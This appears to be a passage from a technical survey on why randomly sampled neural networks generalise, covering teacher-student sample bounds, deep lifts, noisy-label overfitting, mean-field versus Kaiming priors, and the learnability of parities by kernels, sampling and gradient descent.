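For linear networks, Hanin and Paouris show that a large gap between the two largest singular values appears once the depth d is much greater than the width k times its logarithm, and that their ratio then grows at least as fast as e^(cd/k) for some constant c. A linear network with a width of 100 and ten layers is far too shallow for this. Their analysis suggests that sampling would benefit from depth in this way only if depth grew faster than width, whereas practical networks usually have far more units per layer than layers.

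More data helps wide sampled networks in this model only by leaving fewer directions unmeasured. With 15 of 25 directions measured, an infinitely wide sampled network gains no information about the remaining ten, and with 24 measured it still gains none about the last one. Gradient descent from tiny weights can recover the whole matrix once the measurements determine the low-rank solution. After that, its advantage across the whole matrix shrinks steadily with further measurements. Pakman and colleagues found a similar narrowing in binary image classifiers, though the reason for it here is specific to this model.

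With enough data, G&C succeeds even in linear networks. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) used G&C to collect 1,000 random networks with a training loss below 0.01, for linear networks of two, four and six layers learning from a teacher network of the same kind. Their test losses were consistent with a theoretical bound on how many examples are enough for random fitting networks to generalise. This is compatible with the width theorem because a linear network with five inputs computes a matrix with five columns, whatever its width, and five independent, fully labelled examples determine that matrix, leaving no unmeasured direction in which a sampled network could be wrong.

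## Guarantees for sampled networks when a small network explains the data

Random sampling fails in very wide matrix factorisations, but some theorems guarantee its success in other cases. They assume that a small network, the teacher, computes the labels exactly or nearly. They bound the number of examples that Guess and Check (G&C) needs to generalise with a much larger network, often called the student.

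### Counting the guesses

The proofs start from a single function whose error on new data is above ε. It labels N random training examples correctly with probability at most

(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN).

With ε at 5% and 1,000 examples, this is about 10⁻²².

Now take a list of K functions, fixed before anyone sees the data. The probability that at least one of them has an error above ε and still fits is at most K · e^(−εN). This falls below δ once

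N ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Any method that returns a fitting function from the list then has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

G&C seems to have an endless list, but Buzaglo and colleagues show that it effectively uses a finite one. The random draws do not depend on the training data, so we can imagine making them all in advance. The data only determine where G&C stops. Let p be the probability that a draw computes the same function as the teacher. Such a draw fits every possible training set, so G&C never goes past it. The probability that the first K draws include no such function is

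(1 − p)^K ≤ e^(−pK),

which equals δ/2 if K = ln(2/δ)/p. Apart from this small chance of failure, G&C therefore picks from a list of roughly 1/p functions. Putting this K into the condition above, and allowing δ/2 for each of the two ways to fail, shows that

N ≥ (ln(1/p) + 3 · ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4,900 examples guarantee an error below 5% with 99% certainty. Nobody could make 10¹⁰⁰ draws, but the theorem still describes the network that G&C would return.

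The same argument proves the volume hypothesis when N is large enough compared with ln(1/p). Buzaglo and colleagues show that the share of the fitting volume occupied by networks with an error above ε then shrinks exponentially as N grows.

An earlier bound by Valle Pérez and colleagues uses the probability that a random network fits the training data. This probability is at least p, but estimating it requires the data, whereas p can be bounded from below using the architecture and the size of the teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues' bound also holds with high probability for a single sampled network, while the standard PAC-Bayes bound covers the average over sampled networks.

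### Why random weights often match a small teacher

Buzaglo and colleagues use an example about programs to explain why a random network with 100,000 weights can match a given function without an extremely unlikely draw. Suppose a computer reads a string of 1,000 random bits but stops at the first END marker. If a program takes 20 bits including the marker, the other 980 bits can be anything. A random string therefore runs this program with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, however long the string is. Short programs are more likely than long ones because more strings run them.

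*Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) makes the related point that building an object through uniformly random choices differs from choosing uniformly among the finished objects. The paper proves guarantees for random trees that learn Boolean functions, using a procedure that Pakman and colleagues identify as equivalent to G&C. Berchenko concludes that simplicity bias does not depend on the optimiser, and that it arises differently in wide, shallow networks and in deep, narrow ones.

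In a neural network, the unused units play the part of the bits after the marker. Take a student with one hidden layer and no biases, whose weights can each have one of Q values, including zero. It computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of all the others are zero. The weights leading into those other units are then free. With d inputs, w hidden units in the teacher and W in the student, dw + W weights have to take particular values, so

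p ≥ Q^(−(dw + W)).

The table applies this to a teacher with three hidden units, 100 inputs and four possible values per weight. It gives the number of examples that guarantee an error below 5% with 99% certainty. The last column shows how many examples the finite-class bound would require if it counted every weight.

| Student's hidden units | Weights | Weights that must match | Examples needed | Examples if every weight counted |
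|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,100 | 400 | 11,400 | 280,000 |
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 1,300 | 36,400 | 2.8 million |

In the second row, the student has almost three times as many weights as training examples, and the guarantee still holds.

Deeper networks need more matching weights, because every unit that copies the teacher must have zero weights from the unused units in the layer below. For a teacher of width 5 and a student of width 1,000, this fixes about 5,000 of the million weights between two hidden layers. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this count by giving each unit a multiplier, as batch normalisation does. Setting a unit's multiplier and bias to zero turns it off, provided the activation function maps zero to zero. Then only about 2,000 numbers per layer have to match. Similar bounds hold for convolutional networks, with channels in place of units.

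No one knows how small a teacher can be and still fit real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated the teacher size at which their bound for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, would equal the test errors of standard networks. To match ResNet-18's error of about 30%, the teacher could have an eighth as many channels as ResNet-18 and about 241,000 weights. To match ResNet-50's error of about 25%, it could have a twentieth as many channels as ResNet-50 and about 159,000 weights. But the teacher would have to label every photograph correctly, which no known network does. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect teachers, in which the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

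Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, give a shorter proof that also covers imperfect teachers, and extend it to posteriors that weight networks by their loss. They propose measuring the complexity of a dataset by the size of the smallest teacher that does well on it. This measure can explain why test error often falls as a power of the number of examples. If a teacher with error ε needs about 1/ε weights, say, the bound on a sampled network's error is roughly

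ε + (1/ε) / N.

The best choice is ε = 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the error. Dziugaite and Roy compared the power laws from their bounds with measured ones and found evidence that the teachers for standard benchmarks have a minimum size. The guarantees are weaker for real data if those teachers are large.

### Binary networks and noisy labels

If some training labels are wrong, a perfect teacher no longer fits the data. A network that fits must memorise the errors, which could ruin its predictions elsewhere. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove that this damage is limited in networks with binary weights and on-off units, assuming that a small teacher produces the labels and each label is then flipped with probability ε.

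Recording which of N labels flipped takes about N · H(ε) bits, where

H(ε) = −ε · log₂ ε − (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε).

At a noise level of 10%, that is 0.47 bits per example. Harel and colleagues construct a network that memorises the flips in N examples with little more than 0.47N binary weights. They run it alongside the teacher and add two layers that reverse the teacher's output wherever a label flipped. The combined network fits all the noisy labels and can be embedded in a larger student in many ways, as the teacher could. A random student therefore fits with a probability of roughly 2^(−0.47N) or more, reduced by a factor that depends on its number of units.

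The counting argument now gives a bound on the error. G&C needs about 2^(0.47N) draws, and a function that disagrees with a fraction e of the noisy labels fits the training set with probability (1 − e)^N. The expected number of such functions among the draws is at most

2^(0.47N) · (1 − e)^N,

which goes to zero as N grows if e is above 1 − 2^(−0.47), or about 28%. Sampled networks therefore disagree with at most about 28% of new noisy labels, compared with 10% for the teacher. This bound applies even if some inputs are more likely than others to have wrong labels.

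If the flips are independent of the inputs, Harel and colleagues prove that the expected error is close to

2ε(1 − ε),

or 18% at a noise level of 10%. This is the error of a predictor that reverses the teacher's answer on a random 10% of inputs, since it disagrees with a noisy label whenever exactly one of the two has flipped. Measured against the teacher's clean labels, its error is 10%. Harel and colleagues call this tempered overfitting, because fitting the noise makes the predictions worse but leaves them far better than guessing. The network with the fewest weights that fits the data has almost the same error, so random sampling loses little compared with a deliberate search for the smallest network.

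The theorem requires at least 16 layers and a width somewhat greater than N^(3/4), and its error term grows with the number of units divided by N. Sixteen layers of width N^(3/4) contain 16 · N^(3/4) units, so this ratio is 16/N^(1/4). Even ignoring the theorem's logarithms and constants, the ratio falls to 0.1 only at about 655 million examples. The theorem therefore describes sampling on enormous datasets and gives no useful figure for the few hundred images in experiments on binary networks.

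### Deep lifts

With continuous weights, a random draw has no chance of copying a teacher exactly. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version of the guarantee for networks with one hidden layer by assuming that the training inputs lie at least a minimum angle from the boundary where each of the teacher's hidden units switches. For ordinary Gaussian inputs, however, they found this angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than for discrete weights.

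Madhow and Wang extended the argument to ReLU networks of any depth. Under their prior, every weight and bias is drawn uniformly between −M and M. A sampled network fits if each of its outputs on the training data is within a tolerance τ of the correct value, and its error is the probability that its output on a new input is off by more than τ. The teacher must be within τ/2 of the target function, so that a sampled network can differ from the teacher by up to τ/2 and still fit.

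They call their construction a deep lift. For example, the student could have four hidden layers of 100 units, ten inputs between −1 and 1, one output, and M = 1, and the teacher could have two hidden layers of five units.

1. Add two layers to the teacher that pass on the values they receive. The ReLU does not change these values, because they are never negative.
2. Choose five units in every layer of the student to carry the teacher. Their biases and the weights that connect them must be very close to the teacher's.
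3. Turn off the other 95 units in each layer by giving them biases close to −1 and making the weights from the carrying units into them close to zero.
4. Let all the weights that lead out of these 95 units take any value between −1 and 1.

The third step works because a ReLU outputs exactly zero whenever its total input is negative. The units in the teacher's first layer output at most 10 + 1 = 11, and those in its second at most 5 · 11 + 1 = 56, or 57 allowing for inaccurate copying. If the five weights into an extra unit are all within 1/287 of zero, the carrying units contribute at most 5 · 57/287 = 285/287 to its input. A bias between −1 and −285/287 then keeps the total input at or below zero, so the extra unit outputs zero and the small errors in these weights do not affect the network's output.

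The student has 31,500 weights and biases. Of these, 28,595 can take any value. Another 2,755 turn units off, and each falls in its permitted range with probability 1/287. Only the remaining 150 have to be close to the teacher's.

### The role of stability

How close those 150 must be depends on the teacher's stability, meaning how little its output changes when its weights change slightly. A layer with w inputs and weights of size up to M can magnify an error from the layer below by a factor of Mw, so d layers can magnify it by as much as (Mw)^d. Layers that only pass values on do not multiply errors like this, so lengthening the teacher magnifies errors much less than you might expect from the student's depth.

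With a tolerance of 0.01, Madhow and Wang's formulas allow each of the 150 copied numbers a range of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A random draw for one of these numbers falls in its range with a probability of about one in eight million. The bound depends only on the logarithm of this probability.

The rest of the proof compares volumes instead of counting functions. Networks with an error above t fit n random examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so on average the bad fitting networks take up no more than this share of the weight space. The lifts all fit, so the fitting networks take up at least as much space as the lifts do. A sampled network is therefore bad with probability at most

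e^(−tn) · 287^2755 · (8 million)^150.

For an error of 10%, this falls below 1% at about 180,000 examples.

In general, the bound on the error is of order

w · d · W · D / n,

where w and d are the teacher's width and depth, W and D are the student's, and n is the number of examples. The formula leaves out logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of inputs and outputs. The factor d comes from stability, since the logarithm of (Mw)^d is proportional to d.

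Some deep teachers are stable enough to avoid that factor. Madhow and Wang give the example of Barron functions, which are weighted averages of possibly infinitely many ReLU units. Their teacher for such a function passes the input along unchanged and adds one ReLU term to a running total in each layer, so errors add up instead of multiplying. For functions of q inputs, and with a suitable depth for the student, the squared error of a sampled network then falls roughly as

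(W/n)^((q+3)/(2q+3)).

For a fixed width, this matches, up to logarithmic factors, the best rate that any method can guarantee when the labels contain Gaussian noise. Madhow and Wang's result is for labels without noise, so that limit does not settle how sampling compares with the best method in their setting.

They also cover classification, including a posterior over networks that fit the data, which favours lower loss by weighting each network by exp(−β · average loss). With s classes, a network that labels every training example correctly gives the right class a probability of at least 1/s, so its average loss is between zero and ln s. The weighting can therefore make a bad network at most s^β times as likely, which adds β · ln(s)/n to the bound. In ordinary Bayesian inference β equals n, so the added term is ln s, which is more than the error of random guessing. The guarantee is useful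 only for posteriors that depend much less strongly on the loss.

### How the guarantee changes with width

In the example, the product w · W · D is 5 · 100 · 4 = 2,000, while the student has 30,000 weights between its hidden layers. Doubling the student's width doubles the product but quadruples the number of these weights. The last column uses Madhow and Wang's more detailed formula to give the number of examples that guarantee an error below 10% with 99% certainty.

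| Student's width | w · W · D | Weights between hidden layers | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 180,000 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 120,000 | 344,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 3,000,000 | 1.66 million |

At a width of 100, the guarantee needs about six times as many examples as there are weights. It covers networks with more weights than examples only when the width is at least about 550. Madhow and Wang argue that choosing an unnecessarily large network does fairly little harm, and the table supports this in the sense that the number of examples needed grows much more slowly than the number of weights.

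The bound still grows in proportion to width, so for a fixed training set it eventually becomes useless. With 180,000 examples, it passes 100% at a width of about 1,100.

The actual error of sampled networks need not grow in this way, and extra width hardly changed it in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The linear growth may come from the method of proof, which counts only one way of building the teacher's function inside the student, with most units turned off. Random networks can also compute the same function with all units active, and they can generalise well without matching the teacher exactly.

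These theorems also do not compare sampling with gradient descent. If the upper bound on the error of sampled networks is 10%, their actual error could be 8% and that of trained networks 1%, or the reverse. Harel and colleagues' result for independent noise is more precise because it bounds the error of sampled networks from below as well as above, but it does not bound the error of trained networks.

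Buzaglo and colleagues conclude that if bad networks make up an exponentially small share of the fitting volume, an optimiser that often returns one must strongly favour them. Huang and colleagues deliberately produced such a preference by rewarding wrong answers. The theorems do not rule out this preference in ordinary gradient descent, but they show that a method with no preference among fitting networks can generalise if the teacher is small enough and there are enough data.

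### Corrupted labels with continuous weights

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the n training labels by a bounded amount after seeing the inputs. As in the binary case, they look for a fairly small network that fits both the correct and the corrupted labels. They add a narrow spike to the teacher's output at each corrupted example. Four ReLU units are enough to build one:

max{z − a + b, 0} − max{z − a, 0} − max{z − a − b, 0} + max{z − a − 2b, 0}.

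Here z is one coordinate of the input. The sum is zero up to a − b, rises to b at a, stays there until a + b, and returns to zero at a + 2b. If b is small enough, the spike for a corrupted example covers no other training example. The spikes can be spread over the D layers, so each layer needs about 4m/D extra units.

The bound on the error, measured against the correct function, becomes

W · (wD + m) · d / n,

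again without logarithms and constants. The range M must also grow as a power of n, because narrow spikes need steep slopes, but M affects the bound only through its logarithm. If the number of corrupted labels stays fixed while the training set grows, the bound goes to zero.

Madhow and Wang's guarantee is much weaker when a constant fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, because the bound is then of order W · ε, where W is the width. At a width of 100, it reaches 100% with only 1% of the labels corrupted, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Harel and colleagues' bound for binary networks has no such factor of W in its main term. Madhow and Wang's result also requires the depth to grow in proportion to the number of examples, n, and they point out that for a fixed ε the guarantee eventually gets worse as n grows, because of a logarithm of n. The result is therefore better evidence that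 sampling works with a few wrong labels than that it works when a constant fraction of them are wrong.

### Why sampling can still fail in wide matrix factorisations

Alexander and colleagues' width theorem fixes the number of measurements and lets the width grow, a setting in which the positive guarantees stop being informative. The two-by-two example had three known entries and a teacher of width one. For a factorisation of width 100 and depth two, w · W · D / n would be 200/3, or about 67, so a bound of this form would allow any error.

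The two kinds of theorem also measure generalisation differently. The counting argument assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, whereas Alexander and colleagues test only the directions that the measurements left out. If the training examples were random entries of a 5 by 5 matrix, a set of several thousand would almost certainly include all 25 entries, leaving none to predict. A guarantee that needs thousands of examples can therefore hold even if the learner fails completely on entries it has never seen.

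The type of unit matters too. Madhow and Wang's ReLU units have biases, so a sufficiently negative bias turns a unit off over a whole range of incoming weights. The width theorem covers anti-symmetric units in networks without biases. Such a unit responds to almost every input, and it affects the output unless its weights are exactly zero or cancel out. This has zero probability with continuous weights, although weights close to zero can make the effect small. Discrete weights remove this obstacle, and Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem holds for any unit whose response to zero is zero, including tanh, so anti-symmetric units do not cause the failure on their own.

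The priors differ as well. Madhow and Wang use the same range from −M to M at every width, so weights as large as the teacher's are equally common in narrow and wide students. Alexander and colleagues use Kaiming scaling, which makes large weights rarer as width grows. If weights are Gaussian with variance 1/W, where W is the width, the probability that a weight is larger than 1 in absolute value is about 32% at width 1 and about 10⁻²³ at width 100. A wide student sampled this way will therefore hardly ever have a few units with large weights that reproduce the teacher's function.

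## How the scale of the prior changes the effect of width

Networks can have several different infinite-width limits, depending on how quickly the prior shrinks the weights as width grows. Under Kaiming scaling, conditioning on data leaves the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network unchanged, and matrix factorisations sampled at very large width learn nothing about unmeasured directions. Mean-field scaling shrinks the outgoing weights faster, so conditioning on data changes the hidden layers however wide the network is.

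### Two infinite-width limits

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, cover both scalings with one formula. A network with N hidden units has the output

f(x) = (1/N^γ) · (a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x)),

where γ is 1/2 for Kaiming scaling and 1 for mean-field scaling. Moving from one to the other has the same effect as shrinking all the outgoing weights by a factor of √N. A typical random network then outputs about 1/√N instead of about 1, so a very wide one outputs almost zero for every input.

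For example, suppose that, on the only training input, each hidden unit of a sampled network outputs 1 or 0 with equal probability, and that the outgoing weights are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has to output 1, within a narrow tolerance. Under Kaiming scaling, the N terms must add up to √N. This is a typical size for a sum of N random terms, so fitting the input hardly changes how often the hidden units output 1. In a fitting network with 100 hidden units, the expected share that output 1 is about 50.25%, and the excess over 50% shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

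Under mean-field scaling, the terms must add up to N, which almost never happens. If a share u of the units output 1, the sum is Gaussian with variance uN, so it reaches N with a probability of roughly e^(−N/(2u)). A larger share makes a fit more likely, but large shares are themselves unlikely. Combining the two effects, networks that fit with a share u have a probability of roughly e^(−N·c(u)), where

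c(u) = 1/(2u) + ln 2 + u · ln u + (1 − u) · ln(1 − u).

This quantity is smallest at u ≈ 0.72, where it is about 0.79. G&C would therefore need about e^(0.79N) draws, and about 72% of the units would respond to the training input in nearly every network it returned. This share does not fall back to 50% as the network gets wider.

Researchers call such changes in the hidden layers feature learning. It does not occur in the Gaussian process limit. Göring and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer, where each unit's incoming weights keep their prior distribution in the limit. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) describes feature learning in wide Bayesian networks as a rare-event effect, like the one in the example above.

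The Gaussian process limit also assumes that the training set is small compared with the width. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the width, the hidden layers adapt to the labels even under Kaiming scaling, as Helias, Lindner and colleagues show in *Lecture notes* (2026). A real network with thousands of units and tens of thousands of examples may therefore be far from this limit.

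Mean-field scaling also changes the outcome in matrix factorisation. Take a linear network of depth two, with weights of variance 1 and an output that averages over the hidden units. A calculation like the one above gives the cost per unit of producing a matrix. Each singular value σ adds

a − 1 − ½ · ln a, where a = (1 + √(1 + 4σ²)) / 2.

At infinite width, G&C fills in a missing entry with the value that minimises the total cost. If the three known entries of a two-by-two matrix are all 10, this value is about 7.1, while the rank-one answer is 10 and the average answer under Kaiming scaling is 0. If the known entries are all 1/2, the G&C value is about 0.07. Shrinking the prior has the same effect as enlarging the entries, so a smaller prior brings the prediction closer to the rank-one answer, even at infinite width.

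### Why fixed kernels fail on parity

Parity is the standard test of what a fixed kernel cannot learn. The input is a list of d bits, each −1 or 1. The label is the product of k of them, so it is 1 if an even number of those k bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. The learner is not given the positions of those k bits.

A small network can compute any parity. For two bits with sum s, the label is 1 when s is −2 or 2, and −1 when s is 0. Three ReLU units produce exactly these values:

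max{s + 3, 0} − 2 · max{s + 2, 0} + 2 · max{s, 0}.

The sum of k bits can take k + 1 values, and Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that k + 1 units are enough.

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof that kernel methods need a huge number of examples. After training on inputs x₁ to xₙ, a kernel method predicts

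α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ).

The labels affect only the coefficients α, so every possible prediction lies in a space of at most n dimensions that does not depend on the labels. Different parities are perpendicular, in the sense that the product of any two averages to zero over all inputs, and each has length one. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared overlaps of one unit vector with all M candidate parities add up to at most 1. A space of n dimensions can therefore capture at most n of their total squared length M, and the average squared error over the candidates is at least 1 − n/M. To reach an error of ε, the method needs

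n ≥ (1 − ε) · M.

There are about d^k/k! parities of k bits out of d when k is small. With four relevant bits out of 35, the number of parities M is 52,360, so reaching an error of 0.1 takes at least 47,124 examples. This minimum number of examples is polynomial in d for a fixed k, but grows faster than any polynomial if k grows with d. The bound on an average over parities also applies to each parity here, because the kernel of a fully connected network with identically distributed weights treats all bits alike.

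If every bit matters, there is only one candidate, and Hsu's bound is uninformative. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) covers this case for the kernels of wide fully connected networks, which need at least 2^(d−1) · (1 − √ε) examples to reach an error of ε on d-bit inputs. With 20 bits and an error of 0.01, that is about 472,000 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

These bounds apply to the posterior mean in the Gaussian process limit, and a single sampled network has a larger squared error than the mean. Gaussian processes can still do well on images, as Lee and colleagues found, because kernels suit images much better than they suit parities.

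Göring and colleagues trained a network of 512 ReLU units to compute the parity of four out of 35 bits, using noisy gradient descent to sample approximately from the posterior. At some point between 100 and 1,000 training examples, the network suddenly began to align with the target, and its test error then fell rapidly. Only nine of the 512 units became strongly correlated with the target, and these had much larger weights on the four relevant bits than on the other 31. A sampled network of finite width can therefore learn features that a fixed kernel lacks.

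### The cost per hidden unit

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, ask which functions an infinitely wide sampled network can learn under mean-field scaling. They measure the difficulty of a target function y by its reduced entropy,

s(y, ε) = limit of −(1/N) · ln P(L ≤ ε) as the width N grows,

where L is the average squared error over all 2^d inputs and P is probability under the prior. (If the limit does not exist, they take the largest value that the expression keeps approaching.) The prior probability of computing the target to within ε is then roughly e^(−sN). The 0.79 in the example above is a cost of the same kind, but for a single input.

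The earlier guarantee by Buzaglo and colleagues needs a number of examples proportional to ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a random network matches the teacher. Here that would be about sN, which grows without limit as the network gets wider. Vaintrob and Hänni remove this dependence on width. They prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, these statements are equivalent:

- An infinitely wide sampled network learns the target from polynomially many random examples.
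- A sampled network of some polynomial width does so.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with an error that goes to zero as d grows.
- The reduced entropy of the target is at most polynomial in d.

"Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of d, the number of bits. With 100 bits, d³ is a million, while there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

Parity on k bits satisfies the third statement for any k. The theorem excludes ReLU units, but *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) notes that a tanh network also needs a width only proportional to k. An infinitely wide sampled network can therefore learn any parity from polynomially many examples under mean-field scaling, whereas under Kaiming scaling it needs exponentially many if the parity depends on, say, half the bits.

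### Cloning and subsampling

The proof has to show that a small network makes the reduced entropy small, and that a small reduced entropy guarantees a small network. Vaintrob and Hänni prove the first implication by cloning. They start with a teacher whose output is the average over its W hidden units, and build a larger network with m copies of each unit. The average stays the same, so the larger network computes the same function.

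The copies need not be exact. If the hidden layer has d inputs, each unit has d incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight. Requiring each of these d + 2 numbers to be within ρ of the teacher's value costs about

(d + 2) · ln(1/ρ)

per unit, plus a term that depends on the size of the teacher's weights. With 100 inputs and ρ = 0.01, the main term is about 470, whatever the network's width.

In a deeper network, each unit in the second hidden layer has N incoming weights. The m copies of a teacher unit have nearly identical outputs, so only the average of the m weights leading out of them to a given second-layer unit matters. A sample from the prior therefore has to match only W averages for each second-layer unit, and the remaining N − W combinations of weights are free. If all N weights had to be fixed, the prior probability of a suitable unit would shrink as N grows.

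In the deep lifts of Madhow and Wang, a few units compute the teacher's function and the rest are inactive. Cloning has to use the whole layer under mean-field scaling, because a few units of ordinary size would contribute almost nothing to the output.

Cloned networks also exist under Kaiming scaling, but G&C almost never returns them. As width grows, the probability of drawing a cloned network shrinks exponentially, while the probability of fitting a given training set levels off because ordinary hidden units can fit the data. Under mean-field scaling, every way of fitting the data becomes exponentially less likely as width grows, so G&C mostly returns the networks whose probability shrinks most slowly.

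For the converse, Vaintrob and Hänni reduce a very wide sampled network to a small one by subsampling. With one hidden layer, the output is an average over units that behave like independent draws from a common distribution, and a random subset gives nearly the same average. Suppose each unit contributes between −1 and 1. With n units, the probability that the average at a given input is off by more than δ is at most

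2 · e^(−nδ²/2).

For 100 bits and δ = 0.1, about 15,000 units are enough to reproduce the wide network at all 10³⁰ inputs at once, with 99% certainty. The required width n grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

Deeper networks are harder to reduce, because a change in one layer affects the inputs of the next. The proof splits the behaviour of each layer's units into perpendicular directions and measures the strength of each. Since the units' outputs are at most 1 in size, these strengths add up to at most 1, so at most 1/λ directions have a strength of λ or more. The small network preserves the sampled units' behaviour in these strong directions. It uses fresh random weights from the prior in the others, which barely changes the output if λ is small enough.

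Every typical sampled network is therefore close to some network with polynomially many weights. With polynomially many examples, the training loss is reliably close to the test loss for all these small networks at once. So a typical wide sampled network with a low training loss also has a low test loss, and the number of examples needed does not depend on its width.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem covers only inputs that are uniformly random bits, so it does not apply directly to photographs or text. The activation function must be bounded, which excludes ordinary ReLUs but allows tanh and ReLUs with an upper limit.

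The theorem also uses a tempered posterior, which weights each network by

exp(−N · β · training loss),

where β is at most polynomial in d. The factor N is essential. Since fitting the data has a prior probability of roughly e^(−sN), a weighting that stayed fixed as N grew could not compensate for the cost, and the posterior would remain close to the prior. A hard limit on the training loss, as in G&C, would also force a fit, but Vaintrob and Hänni use a hard limit only to define the reduced entropy.

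The bounds get much worse with depth because the exponents of the polynomials grow in proportion to the number of layers. A requirement of d⁴ examples for a shallow network could become d⁴⁰ for one ten times as deep. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that the constants are practical, and they leave finite widths larger than any polynomial to a companion paper. They also do not claim that gradient descent or any other training algorithm finds the posterior, so the theorem is best read as a result about which functions the prior favours.

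### When the prior is right

Sampling has a strong theoretical advantage if the labels come from a network drawn from the prior. Given the training data, the true value y at a test input follows the posterior distribution. The expected squared error of a prediction is therefore the variance of y plus the squared distance from the prediction to the posterior mean. Predicting the posterior mean makes that distance zero, so no method has a lower expected squared error. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) uses this minimum as a lower bound for every learning algorithm, including gradient descent.

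A single sampled network's prediction is another independent draw from the posterior, so its expected squared difference from y is twice the posterior variance, and therefore twice the minimum. *The committee machine* (2018) notes the same factor of two between a single draw and the posterior mean. If the prior is right, gradient descent can therefore at best halve the expected squared error of G&C.

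A similar limit holds for classification. If the posterior gives one of two classes a probability q, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of q and 1 − q. A sampled network is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most twice that. Averaged over labels drawn from the prior, sampled networks therefore make at most twice as many mistakes as trained ones. In Peleg and Hein's experiment on the digits 0 and 7, they made more than four times as many. SGD's advantage on these digits therefore depends on a mismatch between the prior and the task, and a better prior might reduce it.

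Even when the prior is right, the practical gain from Bayesian learning may be small. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) generated data from random ReLU networks with one hidden layer and found that SGD needed almost as few examples as a perfect Bayesian learner needs in theory. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) tested whether penalising large weights would help gradient descent reach the Bayes-optimal error, and found that it made the results worse.

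### Examples and computing time

Parities can separate sampling from gradient descent more sharply, but only if we count examples and computing time separately. Very few examples are enough to identify a parity. A wrong parity agrees with each random example with probability 1/2, so it fits all m examples with probability 2^(−m). There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 bits out of 100, so with about 103 examples, the chance that any wrong choice fits them all is less than 1%. More generally, *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) gives the minimum for a parity of k bits out of d as roughly k · log d examples.

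If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination can find the right bits in polynomial time, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2. Shoshani and Shamir note that a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

Gradient descent can fail even with unlimited data. Shoshani and Shamir studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian starting weights, trained with the exact average gradient over all inputs plus random noise at each step. They proved that, for any fixed parity of k bits, the loss hardly improves unless the number of steps, or another quantity such as the width, is exponential in k.

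A random unit carries almost no information about the parity. Flipping one of the k relevant bits always flips the label but usually doesn't change whether the unit is on, so positive and negative contributions to the gradient nearly cancel. For a parity of 100 bits, the average squared correlation between the label and whether a random unit is on is less than 10⁻¹⁰. The noise overwhelms this small signal, so the weights move at random.

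Different starting weights can remove the obstacle in special cases. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that gradient descent learns the parity of all d bits in polynomially many steps if every incoming weight starts at −1 or 1. Then

w·x = d − 2 · (number of places where w and x differ),

and whether this number of differences is even or odd determines the label, up to a sign that depends only on w. The network therefore has to learn only a function of one number. With Gaussian starting weights, noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss does no better than guessing in polynomially many steps. Here too, the scale and shape of the distribution that supplies the starting weights can decide whether training succeeds.

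This choice of starting weights is not enough for parities on about half the bits. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that SGD with large batches and limited gradient precision cannot learn them in polynomial time from any starting distribution that treats the bits alike. In an experiment in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), a network learned its training set but predicted the parity of new images no better than random guessing. Shoshani and Shamir point out, however, that SGD can learn any parity with an artificial architecture and starting weights that make the network carry out Gaussian elimination.

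When the label depends on only a few input bits, gradient descent does much better. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that SGD learns sparse parities in close to the fewest steps that researchers believe possible with noisy labels. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) proves that gradient descent learns them under specially chosen input distributions, where no linear model of polynomial size can approximate them.

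Sampling under mean-field scaling needs fewer examples than either kernels or SGD. In *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics*, Suzuki, Wu and colleagues (2023) analysed a network with one hidden layer that learns by noisy gradient descent with a penalty on large weights. At infinite width, the noise and the penalty make training balance a low training loss against keeping the units close to a Gaussian prior. They showed that the units can represent a parity of k bits while each departs from the prior by at most order d · k · (log k)². The number of examples needed for a given test error is then proportional to d for any fixed k, but their guarantee requires a width and a number of steps both exponential in d.

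The table compares the methods for uniformly random inputs and a fixed k of at least 3. All rows omit constant factors, and all but the last also omit logarithmic factors.

| Method | Examples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | at least d^k | polynomial |
| SGD, two-layer network | d^(k−1) | polynomial |
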